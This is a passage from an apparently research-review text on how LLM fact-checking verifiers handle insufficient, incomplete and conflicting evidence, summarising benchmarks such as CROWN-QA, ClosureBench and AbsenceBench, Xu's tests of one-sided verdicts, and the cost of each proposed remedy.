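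Because this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, a model can apply it to new material. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort about 1,450 questions from three datasets by whether their context was sufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In the dataset whose questions require combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the documents came with the dataset. The researchers then marked each model's response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

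Adding documents made models abstain less. The share of questions they declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since many of the documents contained the answer. Gemini must have been able to answer some questions without documents, so its 100% rate probably reflects how it interpreted the instructions more than its uncertainty.

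When the context was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Overall, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that needed several facts. Claude abstained more than the other two large models, but it also got fewer of these questions right. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may raise a model's confidence. They also retrained smaller models on examples answered with "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

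Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the percentages no longer describe the models people use. Two studies from November 2026 repeat the general experiment with claims and more recent open models. Both tested Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters on several kinds of insufficient evidence, so together they allow a comparison that Joren and colleagues could not make.

| What the judge's evidence came from | Claims | Directional verdicts |
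|---|---|---|
| Small store with nothing on the claim's subject | 39 | 0 or 1 |
| Passages written for other claims on similar topics | 300 | 43 (14%) |
| The annotators' own evidence for claims they labelled "not enough evidence", mixed with unrelated passages | 45 | at most 12 (27%) |
| Small store with sentences about a related claim | 26 | 14 or 15 (54–58%) |
| All of Wikipedia | 65 | 48 (74%) |

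The second and third rows come from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, which used 300 AVeriTeC claims with two packets of evidence for each. One packet held the annotators' questions and answers together with items written for other claims. The other held only items written for other claims, which a program had selected because their wording resembled that of the claim being checked. The model could not search and had no information about where each passage came from. Similar wording made the second packet look relevant, so it was a harder test than a random sentence, but most of its passages did not come close to settling the claim.

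The remaining rows come from Pavlíček and colleagues, who checked 65 claims against two collections of evidence. The claims were labelled "not enough information" and came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, a later set written to be difficult for automated systems. The first collection had only about 50 passages for each dataset, all of them sentences that annotators had marked as evidence for some claim. Claims without evidence had contributed nothing to it, so it held nothing on the subject of 39 of the 65. The other 26 were variants of claims that did have evidence, so a search returned sentences about the right subject that addressed a slightly different claim. Nearly all the errors occurred on these 26 claims.

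The second collection was all of Wikipedia as distributed with FEVER, about 5.4 million pages. The claims, the model and the limit on the number of passages stayed the same. The search could now find pages on the subject of every claim, and correct "not enough information" verdicts fell from 49 of 65 to 14. Nearly all the new errors were true-or-false verdicts. On claims that had evidence, the model was correct on 101 of 128 with each collection.

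The last row has a serious weakness, however. FEVER's annotators had only a few minutes for each claim, so a search over 5.4 million pages may find evidence they missed, and a correct verdict would then be counted as an error. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check how many of the 48 directional verdicts had good grounds, so 74% is an upper limit. In some of the verdicts without good grounds, the judge may have treated the lack of a mention on a page as disproof, which is a separate kind of error. But the pipeline's validation rules had already changed some directional verdicts to "not enough information", so the model on its own overcommitted slightly more often than the table shows.

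Even so, the order of the rows fits what the competition readers found. They examined evidence that systems had retrieved from large collections for particular claims, and also found true-or-false verdicts on about 70% of the packets they considered insufficient. A test with unrelated evidence would have missed most of the problem.

This account implies a higher figure in the third row than the one observed, because the annotators' evidence was certainly on the subject. Three larger judges did even better, correctly answering "not enough evidence" on 36 to 42 of the 45 claims. The packets may have been easier to read than web pages, since they held short questions and answers. The prompt also asked for evidence covering the whole claim. But a strict prompt has drawbacks. The judge that was right on 42 of these 45 claims was right on only 57 of the 210 that the evidence did settle.

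### When the model already knows

A true-or-false verdict on insufficient evidence may still match the facts if the model learned them in training. In the 300 packets with no evidence for the claim, the model gave 43 true-or-false verdicts, and 27 matched the fact-checkers' label. A 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family gave only 21 such verdicts, and 17 matched.

Luck explains some of this. In that sample, 35% of the claims were supported and 35% were refuted, so random verdicts would match the label about 35% of the time, or in 15 of 43 cases and 7 of 21. The models did much better, either because they remembered something about the claims, many of which concern widely reported events, or because the passages written for other claims sometimes helped. The study cannot separate these explanations.

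The error rate therefore depends on whether the verdicts are judged against the packet or against the fact-checkers' label. All 43 verdicts (14% of the claims) are wrong as strict readings of the packet, but only 16 (5%) fail to match the label. For the larger judge, the two rates are 7% and 1%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows why a model can take a side with no evidence at all. The odds that a claim is true after reading a packet are

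odds before reading × (chance of such a packet if the claim is true ÷ chance of such a packet if it is false).

A packet about something else is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. If the model began with odds of 9 to 1 against the claim, because it remembers the story or because claims of this kind are usually false, it ends with a 90% probability that the claim is false. That is enough for "refuted" under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8. If the packet instead contains one weak passage supporting the claim, twice as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 9 to 2 against. The probability that the claim is false is still 82%, so the verdict is "refuted" even though the only evidence in the packet supports the claim.

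Neither verdict is unreasonable as a guess about what is true. In the training data for the image competition, 95.3% of the claims were false, so a system that always answered "refuted" without reading anything would have been right that often. But someone who asks a verifier what the evidence shows gets the guess the model would have made without it, presented as a finding about the evidence. If that guess came from an old news story or a rumour common in the training text, the reader has no way to tell.

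In question answering, models can reach a correct answer without sufficient evidence in several ways. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models they tested correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. They think most of these answers came from the models' training. Yet models still got some questions right after Joren and colleagues excluded those that the models could answer without any documents. The cases they read showed several other reasons. Some questions had only two possible answers. In others, the model guessed the intended meaning of an ambiguous question or supplied a missing link. For example, one question was about the original voice of the character in the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the documents, Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, so the model only had to infer that the game was about Mickey. In other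 cases, the model that sorted the contexts had mislabeled them.

A true-or-false verdict has only two possible answers, so a verifier that guesses without evidence is right far more often than a question-answering model that guesses a name or a date. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a verifier used its evidence.

Missing links are harder to judge, because some background knowledge is always necessary. The sentence about the train to Marseille shows where Ali lives only if the reader knows that no train runs from Texas to France. Few people would want a verifier to withhold a verdict because no document says so. But there is no sharp line between using this kind of knowledge and filling a real gap in the evidence from the model's memory, and two careful annotators can disagree about which a model has done. Some of the apparent overcommitment in these studies is probably disagreement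 about how much a reader may take for granted.

The most direct way to find out how much a model's memory contributes to its verdicts is to run the same claims without evidence and compare the results. In the November study, the 9-billion-parameter judge gave 43 verdicts without the proper evidence, and 33 of them matched its verdicts with that evidence. Researchers can also change the evidence so that it contradicts what the model has learned, as VitaminC does with its rewritten sentences.

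A third approach is to use claims that are too recent for the model to know. Cao and colleagues split their test claims at January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. If the systems had relied heavily on memory, their scores should have dropped on later claims. Scores rose for six of the seven systems, and the winner's went from 0.53 to 0.73. Cao and colleagues think this is because evidence about recent events is easier to find. The comparison is weak, since only 22 claims were recent enough and not all the systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also doesn't isolate withheld verdicts.

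### More searching, larger models and reasoning

Several systems automatically look for more evidence when they don't have enough. One team's system in the 2025 competition asked new questions and tried again whenever its verdict was "not enough evidence", up to a fixed number of rounds. This is sound when the missing fact exists, but otherwise it biases the system towards a true-or-false verdict, because the search stops at the first such verdict and continues after every "not enough evidence". Suppose that a model wrongly gives a true-or-false verdict on 20% of insufficient sets of evidence, and that it sees a fresh set each round. The chance that it gives at least one such verdict in four rounds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The real figure would be lower, since the same model reads similar documents each time and the rounds are therefore not independent. Despite this bias, the 2025 system's score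 of 0.07 on claims with too little evidence was above that year's average.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested longer searches more systematically. Their most elaborate version was an agent that chose its own searches, read the results and decided which passages to give to the judge. They compared it with a single search per claim on 714 new claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, all checked against all of Wikipedia.

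| | Single search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per claim | about 1 | 8.8 |
| Correct on claims labelled "not enough information" (238) | 67 | 90 |
| Correct on claims with evidence (476) | 331 | 297 |
| All the annotators' evidence for one answer in the packet (488) | 309 | 233 |

(The last row includes a few more claims than the row above it because the published counts differ.) The agent correctly withheld a verdict more often, but the last row suggests that this reflects missing evidence rather than more careful investigation. The agent passed the decisive evidence to the judge less often than a single search did, so the judge probably had less to base a true-or-false verdict on, whether or not one was warranted. Overall accuracy was 1.5 points lower with the agent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

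A simpler version prompted the model after each search to judge whether the packet was sufficient and, if not, to identify what was missing. This changed very few verdicts. In the most stable run on the original 293 claims, it corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong.

Using a larger model neither reliably prevents nor reliably causes verdicts on insufficient evidence. In 2024 Joren and colleagues found that large models tended to answer wrongly when the context was insufficient, while small ones made mistakes or abstained even when it was sufficient. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the larger judge gave a true-or-false verdict half as often as the smaller one when the evidence was missing, but it also gave verdicts less often when it had the evidence. The study's researchers conclude that the models did not distinguish the two situations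 well and differed mainly in how readily they gave a verdict at all. They warn against treating either pattern as an effect of size.

They also tried dividing the work among several roles. Two copies of a model proposed quotations for or against the claim, and a third copy, the auditor, read each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. A program checked that the quotations were genuine and gave a true-or-false verdict only if the auditor had accepted one. When the 9-billion-parameter model filled every role and the proper evidence was missing, this procedure still gave such verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims, only slightly fewer than the 43 the model gave on its own.

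One of the 38 was the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a question about where an unrelated statement had appeared, with the answer "A prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted this answer as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed because the evidence seemed to identify the source as a prank. The quotation was genuine, but the program could not detect that it was about a different statement. The same model had correctly withheld a verdict when it read the whole packet alone. With the 27-billion-parameter model as auditor, the procedure rejected this quotation and gave true-or-false verdicts on only 25 claims, compared with 21 for the larger model alone.

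All these judges ran with their reasoning output switched off, so the rates may not apply to models that reason before answering. Such models might give true-or-false verdicts more often, since models in AbstentionBench abstained less after reasoning training. But Kirichenko and colleagues tested those models on questions, not on claims with evidence packets. Rerunning the November packets with reasoning switched on would show whether verifiers also abstain less when they reason.

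## When missing information is read as disproof

When none of the retrieved pages mentions what a claim asserts, a verifier may treat that as evidence that the claim is false. This is sometimes correct. If a ship's full passenger list omits a name, that person was not a passenger, but the same omission from a newspaper report on the voyage is almost no evidence of that.

### What a record must cover

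*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a benchmark built around this difference. One example asks whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it holds the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if the list is the official index of the main track, because such a paper may have appeared in another track.

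A missing entry therefore justifies "false" only if the record is complete for whatever it covers and covers everything the claim is about. Min and colleagues write the second condition as S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope of the evidence. The main-track index is complete, but it is too narrow for this question and would settle only a question about the main track.

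Bayes' rule gives the same result for complete records and also shows how much a failed search of partial records lowers the odds. Suppose a list contains a share r of all the titles, picked without regard to their wording. If no paper has the phrase in its title, the list can't show one. If exactly one paper does, the list misses it with probability 1 − r. Not finding it therefore multiplies the odds that the paper exists by 1 − r, which is zero for a complete list. If the odds start even, a list with half the titles lowers them to 1 to 2, a probability of one third. A list with three quarters of the titles lowers the probability to 20%, just low enough for "refuted" under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8.

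So a partial record can still count against a claim, and AVeriTeC's guidelines rely on this when they let annotators refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian. CROWN-QA instead labels the answer unknown if the record has any gap, however small. That is the safer convention, because a verifier seldom knows r and the calculation fails if whoever compiled the list had a reason to leave the title out.

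Database theorists have had names for these policies since the 1970s. The closed-world assumption treats anything that a database neither states nor implies as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. A local closed-world assumption treats the database as complete for some kinds of fact and possibly incomplete for the rest. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a record showing that a piece of software passed its tests, plus a rule that software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record contains no approval. The claim that the software may go live is therefore unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. Under a local closed-world assumption, it is false only if the record is treated as complete about what may go live.

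Most fact-checking relies on sources that are complete on some subjects and incomplete on others. For example, an encyclopedia's list of a country's presidents is probably complete, but its biography of one president leaves out most of that person's life.

### Identical facts, different coverage

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of items about invented student records, grant rules, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. Both items in a pair have the same question and facts, and the fact the question asks about is always missing. In one item, the record covers the whole question, so the correct answer is no. In the other, the correct answer is unknown because the record is either partial or complete only for a different scope, such as another period or population. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the items right but never a whole pair.

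The items signal completeness in four ways. Some state it explicitly ("this is the complete list"), and others paraphrase it, for example by calling the source an official registry of all such items. A third group only implies it through the type of source, so a "master index" is complete and a "highlights digest" is not. The last group prominently mentions a complete source but doesn't establish that the entries shown are all of it.

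Min and colleagues report two error rates. Over-closure is the share of "unknown" items that a model answers with "no". Under-closure is the share of "no" items that it answers with "unknown". In a verifier, over-closure would be an unjustified "refuted" verdict, and under-closure would be a needless abstention. The table gives both rates in percent, with over-closure first.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
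|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37 / 22 | 41 / 12 | 76 / 1 |
| Rule stated | 27 / 13 | 13 / 20 | 45 / 5 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 25 / 5 |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13 / 31 | 12 / 22 | 31 / 7 |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 9 / 42 | 17 / 13 | 52 / 2 |

Without a rule, all three models were more likely to treat missing information as disproof than to withhold a verdict needlessly. Stating the rule helped, as did step-by-step reasoning, though the reasoning didn't reduce Qwen's tendency to treat missing information as disproof. The other additions mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. A second look made Qwen answer "unknown" far more often and Gemma somewhat less often.

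The results behind these averages are very uneven. The next table shows how often the models got both items right when the second record was partial. The prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Signal of completeness | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Paraphrased | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Implied by the type of source | 9% | 15% | 6% |
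| Complete source mentioned but not shown in full | 33% | 76% | 62% |

The models could apply the rule when the text stated whether the record was complete, but they mostly failed when they had to infer this from the type of source. In one such pair, the models are asked whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and are given three other titles. The two versions differ only in whether those titles come from a "master index" (complete) or a "highlights digest" (partial). On pairs of this type, Haiku answered "no" to 93% of the complete versions and about 78% of the partial ones, so the name of the source made little difference.

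Some of these items are debatable. Min and colleagues set the labels when they constructed the items and checked only a sample by hand. A careful reader might object that even a master index that "lists these paper titles" could list others too. But that objection would lead the reader to answer "unknown" more often, and the models nearly always answered "no".

The models handled scope mismatches better. Without a rule, Haiku answered "no" to both items in 68% of the pairs with a partial record, but in only 13% of the pairs where the second record had the wrong scope. A likely reason is that a model can compare "main track only" with "all tracks" in the question, while a highlights digest doesn't list the titles it leaves out.

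In another condition, the models had to write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence covered the whole question. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence (45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's). What a model wrote down may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the pattern fits the failure on implied completeness.

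Min and colleagues repeated the test with real documents. For conference proceedings, the models saw the full title indexes of two collections, the full index of only one, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "no" for every full pair of indexes and "unknown" for 98% of the single indexes, but "unknown" for only 28% of the selections. Gemma correctly answered "unknown" for 3% of the selections and Qwen for 67%. All three models did better on the "Highlights" section of drug labels, which states that it does not contain all the information needed to use the drug. They correctly answered "unknown" on 85% to 100% of these items.

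All three models are small, and larger ones may be better at judging sources. The study does not test this.

### Errors in the other direction

In the ClosureBench experiments, models did not have to infer anything about the source. Each prompt contained a few facts and rules in formal language, the assumption that applied, and the kinds of fact for which the record was complete. Belardinelli and colleagues ran 320 such scenarios under the open, closed and locally closed assumptions, changing nothing else.

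Several models were too cautious under the local assumption, where the record was complete for the fact in question and a missing fact therefore counted as false. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered correctly 62% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.5 57%, and most of their errors were answers of "unknown". Both were always right when the record was open. When the task was to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, each asked for more information in over 20% of the cases where it should have denied the request. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, so the prompts were probably clear enough.

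One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, again read missing information as disproof when a second source was added. The prompt declared one source complete for certain facts and the other partial. The model treated a gap in a source not declared complete as disproof in 30% of the relevant cases, and made the opposite mistake in 5%.

The two benchmarks are hard to compare because they used different models and one was written in formal language. Together, they suggest that models handle missing information inconsistently. Models tend towards "no" when the evidence is a list in ordinary prose, but often towards "unknown" when it is a formal record with stated rules. A verifier tested on only one kind of evidence could therefore appear much more or less cautious than it is on the other.

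### Why gaps are hard to notice

To recognise that a record is partial, a model has to notice that something is absent, and evidence suggests that language models are bad at this even in simple cases. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted. It asked the models to list what was missing, which an ordinary program can do almost instantly.

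Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on had the highest average F1 of the 14 models, at 71%. GPT-4.1 scored 49%. No model scored above 40% on the code. When Fu and colleagues instead inserted extra lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. The insertion scores are somewhat inflated, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and must have stood out.

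Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each step, the model weights each position in the text by its relevance. An inserted line can receive weight, but a deleted line has no position in the edited copy to be weighted. To test this explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" in place of each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52%.

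This is suggestive, but the marker also shows the model where the gaps are, so it only has to look up what belongs there. That would help almost any reader. Scores also stayed well below 100%, so something else must be difficult too. The model can still attend to the deleted lines in the original, and part of the difficulty may be making hundreds of comparisons without skipping any. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Fu and colleagues add that success on their test would not prove much, since it covers only literal deletions and the model can see both versions.

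Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a more realistic case. Some doctors use software that drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation, and a second model may check the note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, and measured how often the checking model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight checker designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, with 0.5 being chance.

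Markers can't help with omissions, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing. Fox and colleagues had more success when one model listed the facts that the transcript established and another checked whether each was in the note. The omission scores below come from 151 pairs that they had set aside for testing.

| Checker | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score for the note | 0.57 |
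| The same, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 |
| The same, with more room to reason but no list | 0.67 |
| The same, with both | 0.70 |
| A separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.79 |

The list replaces an open question about what is missing with specific questions about whether each named fact is present. This only partly solves the problem. A version that flagged a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of those without. A single long prompt telling the model to list and check the facts caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both did badly when the deleted fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. The long prompt caught 4 of 57 such notes, and the other method caught none.

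A claim names one fact to look for, so it is comparatively easy for a claim verifier to find that the evidence doesn't mention it, and CROWN-QA's prompts with the rule even say so. But the verifier has no list of everything else the record should contain. The clinical checker could take its list from the transcript, whereas a verifier given three conference titles has no transcript showing that there were 300.

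### A rule against refuting from silence

One response is to forbid the inference. The prompt in *LLMpedia* allows "refuted" only for an explicit contradiction and gives three examples. If the claim is that a school was founded in 1920 and the evidence gives the date as 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence states only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the verdict is "insufficient". The verdict is also "insufficient" if the claim is that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum and the evidence doesn't mention the Bauhaus. According to *LLMpedia*, a judge without this rule confuses "does not mention" with "refutes" and counts too many claims as false.

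The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, sometimes broke the rule anyway. An ordinary program therefore searched its explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed any matching "refuted" verdict to "insufficient". This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. The filter can miss cases that are worded differently, and it would also change a sound refutation if the explanation said that the page "does not mention 1920 and gives 1850". A human reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind based on Wikipedia and agreed with 82% of the "refuted" verdicts, 88% of the "supported" ones and 94% of the "insufficient" ones. Agreement was lowest for "refuted" because people and the judge most often disagreed about whether the evidence contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it.

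The rule also has a drawback. A full list of Nobel laureates cannot refute the claim that a particular chemist won the prize under this rule, because the list doesn't explicitly state that the chemist didn't win. In the project's main result, the judge labeled 1.2% of claims refuted and 30.5% insufficient in articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers. A claim about an invented award that no page mentions is labeled insufficient, so the 1.2% figure doesn't show that few of the claims were false.

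The rule is probably still a sensible default for search results, because they are nearly always incomplete. The pipeline of Pavlíček and colleagues passes at most eight passages to the judge. If those are eight entries from an official register, presented under the register's name, they look like the complete list. The CROWN-QA results suggest that a judge without such a rule is likely to answer "refuted" when the claim concerns an entry that was left out, whether by the search or by an interested party. The verdict would cite a genuine and relevant official source, so a program that checks quotations would not catch the error.

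A line such as "8 of 312 entries" would probably prevent many of these errors. It shows the gap in the text, as the markers did in the poems and the notice did in the drug labels, and the program that shortened the register can count the entries it left out. A statement that the record is complete may be less reliable, since several models in ClosureBench were told this and still answered "unknown".

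## One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence

When there is real evidence both for and against a claim, a verifier can report the conflict or take a side. Taking a side is sometimes right, for instance when one source is out of date. Xu studied claims for which AVeriTeC's annotators had decided that taking a side was wrong. Xu calls a true-or-false verdict on such a claim a "cherry-pick override", because the verifier is given evidence for both sides but its verdict reflects only one.

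For example, Xu's panel of three models had a label for conflicting evidence but labeled the claim that face masks cause hypoxia "refuted", despite the qualification about lung patients.

### Four judges and 150 conflicts

Xu's main test used 285 AVeriTeC claims. Annotators had labelled 150 as conflicting and 35 as not enough evidence. The other 100 were settled, with 50 supported and 50 refuted. Each judge read the annotators' questions and answers, so a poor search could not have caused it to miss one side. The judges were two commercial models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two open models (gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4). Xu switched their reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

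| Judge | Took a side on conflicting evidence | Took a side on insufficient evidence | Correct on settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

Mistral gave the fewest one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, but this was partly because it used the conflicting label freely. It also gave that label to 18% of the settled claims, more than any other judge.

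All these figures come from a prompt that pushes the judge towards the conflicting label. It lists four situations that call for the label, forbids reducing such a case to "refuted", and gives three worked examples, all answered "conflicting". Xu also tried a neutral prompt that only named the four labels and explained each in a short clause. With that prompt, the judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

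Some of that increase may have occurred only because the judges lacked AVeriTeC's rules, since they were unlikely to infer from a short clause that the conflicting label also covers misleading omissions. A third prompt kept a proper definition and the ban on reducing conflicts to "refuted", but dropped the list of situations and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate stayed at 29.3% and Claude's rose by only about three points, so the definition and the ban were enough for these two models, but not for the open models. The rate rose to 62% for gpt-oss-120b and 47% for Mistral.

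The detailed prompt probably also produced more false conflict labels on settled claims, though Xu's account is inconsistent. Xu writes in one place that these labels were rarer under the neutral prompt and in another that they were rarer under the detailed one. The published differences fit the first statement. If that statement is correct, the detailed prompt prevented 51 one-sided verdicts by GPT-5.6 Terra on the 150 conflicting claims and added 9 false conflict labels on the 100 settled ones. For Mistral, it prevented 57 one-sided verdicts and added 15 false conflict labels.

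The judges also took a side on some claims with insufficient evidence. The table shows lower rates for these claims than for those with conflicting evidence, but with only 35 claims the difference is uncertain for Claude and Mistral. Xu repeated the test on 250 claims from VitaminC, creating conflicts by joining a sentence that supports a claim to one that refutes it. There the judges took a side on 24% to 38% of the claims with conflicting evidence and 38% to 48% of those with insufficient evidence. gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate on AVeriTeC's conflicts but the lowest on VitaminC's. Xu concludes that the judges avoid answering that evidence is insufficient or conflicting, and that conflict does not especially trigger one-sided verdicts.

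### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

A judge may give a one-sided verdict because it failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected the conflict and taken a side anyway. To separate these explanations, Xu started a new conversation with each judge and showed it the claim and the same evidence, without any verdict labels or mention of fact-checking. The judge had to report whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each. A side without a quotation counted as absent.

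Before running the test, Xu set three conditions for trusting a judge's answers:

- It had to find both sides in at least 70% of the claims that it had itself labelled conflicting.
- It had to find both sides in fewer than half of the settled claims that it had judged correctly.
- It had to find both sides more often in the conflicts it had overridden than in those settled claims, by a margin too large to be chance.

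GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude met all three conditions, but the open models, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral, failed the first. In claims they had themselves labelled conflicting, gpt-oss-120b found both sides only 56% of the time and Mistral 54%. Because their answers to the question often missed conflicts they had already reported, their failure to find one elsewhere would mean little, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

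GPT-5.6 Terra recognised 29 of the 44 conflicts it had overridden with a one-sided verdict (66%), and Claude recognised 28 of 45 (62%). Among settled claims they had judged correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra found two sides in only 7.5% and Claude in 12%. Both also seldom found two sides where the evidence was insufficient, so they were not simply agreeing with the question.

Another experiment gave similar results without asking the judge about conflict afterwards. The judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list in its context. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its own list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude's 33 one-sided verdicts. The shares were lower for gpt-oss-120b (27 of 58) and Mistral (13 of 37).

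Xu infers that the two commercial models could recognise most of these conflicts but that this did not change their verdicts. Xu also points to a 2026 study by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in which larger models could flag that a fact might have changed and still not adjust their answers. Xu acknowledges, however, that asking about two sides directs a model's attention to them, and that the model may not have considered both when it gave its verdict.

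A judge may also have registered both sides and rated one much stronger. Someone who takes the face-mask claim to be about ordinary wearers could reasonably treat the point about lung patients as minor and answer "refuted". Xu's test can't distinguish such weighing from ignoring the conflict, but it does show that failure to detect the other side explains at most about a third of these two models' overrides.

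Xu also checked gpt-oss-120b's next-word probabilities for signs of hesitation. On the 57 conflicts the model overrode in that run, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely words at the start of the verdict. But the required format put a short explanation before the verdict, so by then the model had already written its conclusion and was only copying it. The probabilities therefore do not show whether it had considered the label earlier.

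### Remedies and their costs

Xu tested most remedies on a panel of three older models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini). Each method below the table's second row adds a rule to the four-label panel.

| Method | Took a side on conflicting evidence | Correct on settled claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels, majority vote | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four labels, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
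| "Conflicting" if any judge chooses it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Average confidence of at least 0.9 | 10.7% | 65% |
| Structural veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Structural veto and confidence of at least 0.9 | 6.0% | 56% |

Adding the fourth label made the largest difference. This is unsurprising, because a judge with three labels can avoid taking a side only by answering "not enough evidence", which is also wrong when the evidence conflicts. However, the panel also wrongly gave the new label to 17 of the 100 settled claims.

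Voting did not help much. With three labels, the panel took a side slightly more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone (88.7% against 84.0%), although this difference did not appear on VitaminC. With four labels, the panel took a side on 27 conflicting claims for which Xu had all three judges' votes. The judges were unanimous on 14 of them, and on the other 13 the majority outvoted a judge that had not taken a side. One of these 13 claims was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. One judge chose "conflicting" because the evidence described restrictions on flags in Northern Ireland, but the other two followed the general rule and answered "refuted". Letting any single judge impose the conflicting label would have caught this case, but it lowered accuracy on settled claims by 11 points across the sample.

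A confidence threshold of 0.9 blocked 12 of the panel's 28 overrides and 13 of its 78 correct verdicts on settled claims. It blocked a larger share of the overrides but did not separate the two groups cleanly. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it overrode a conflict and 0.93 when it was correct on a settled claim. Poor calibration on settled claims does not explain this overlap, because the expected calibration error there was only 0.07. Xu's explanation is that confidence measures how firmly a judge prefers one direction, and a judge can hold a firm preference when there is evidence on both sides, as the panel did on face masks.

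The structural veto instead uses the evidence on each part of the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 divides the claim into parts and marks the evidence on each as supporting, refuting, mixed or insufficient. If any part is marked mixed, an ordinary program changes a true-or-false verdict to "conflicting". This caught the face-mask claim and 12 other overrides, but it also flagged 21 of the 100 settled claims. One was the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime, which the evidence strongly supported. The model had marked the evidence on a minor part of it as mixed. When Xu based the verdict itself on this analysis, accuracy on settled claims fell to 39%.

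Combining the veto with the threshold produced the fewest overrides, but largely by giving fewer verdicts. When Xu compared the combination with the threshold alone at equal answer rates, its selective error was slightly higher at a 28.8% answer rate (22.0% against 20.7%) and about four points lower at 25.6%. Using both signals ranked the overrides better than using confidence alone, so the signals contain different information, but Xu could not turn that into a reliably better rule with this sample.

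Xu tested the remaining remedy on the four newer judges by having them list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra's override rate fell from 29% to 18% (17 fewer overrides), but its false conflict labels rose from 9% to 20% of settled claims (11 more). Claude's override rate fell from 30% to 22%, with a small and uncertain rise in false conflict labels. Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved, with its override rate falling from 48% to 39% and no increase in false conflict labels. Mistral's override rate did not fall.

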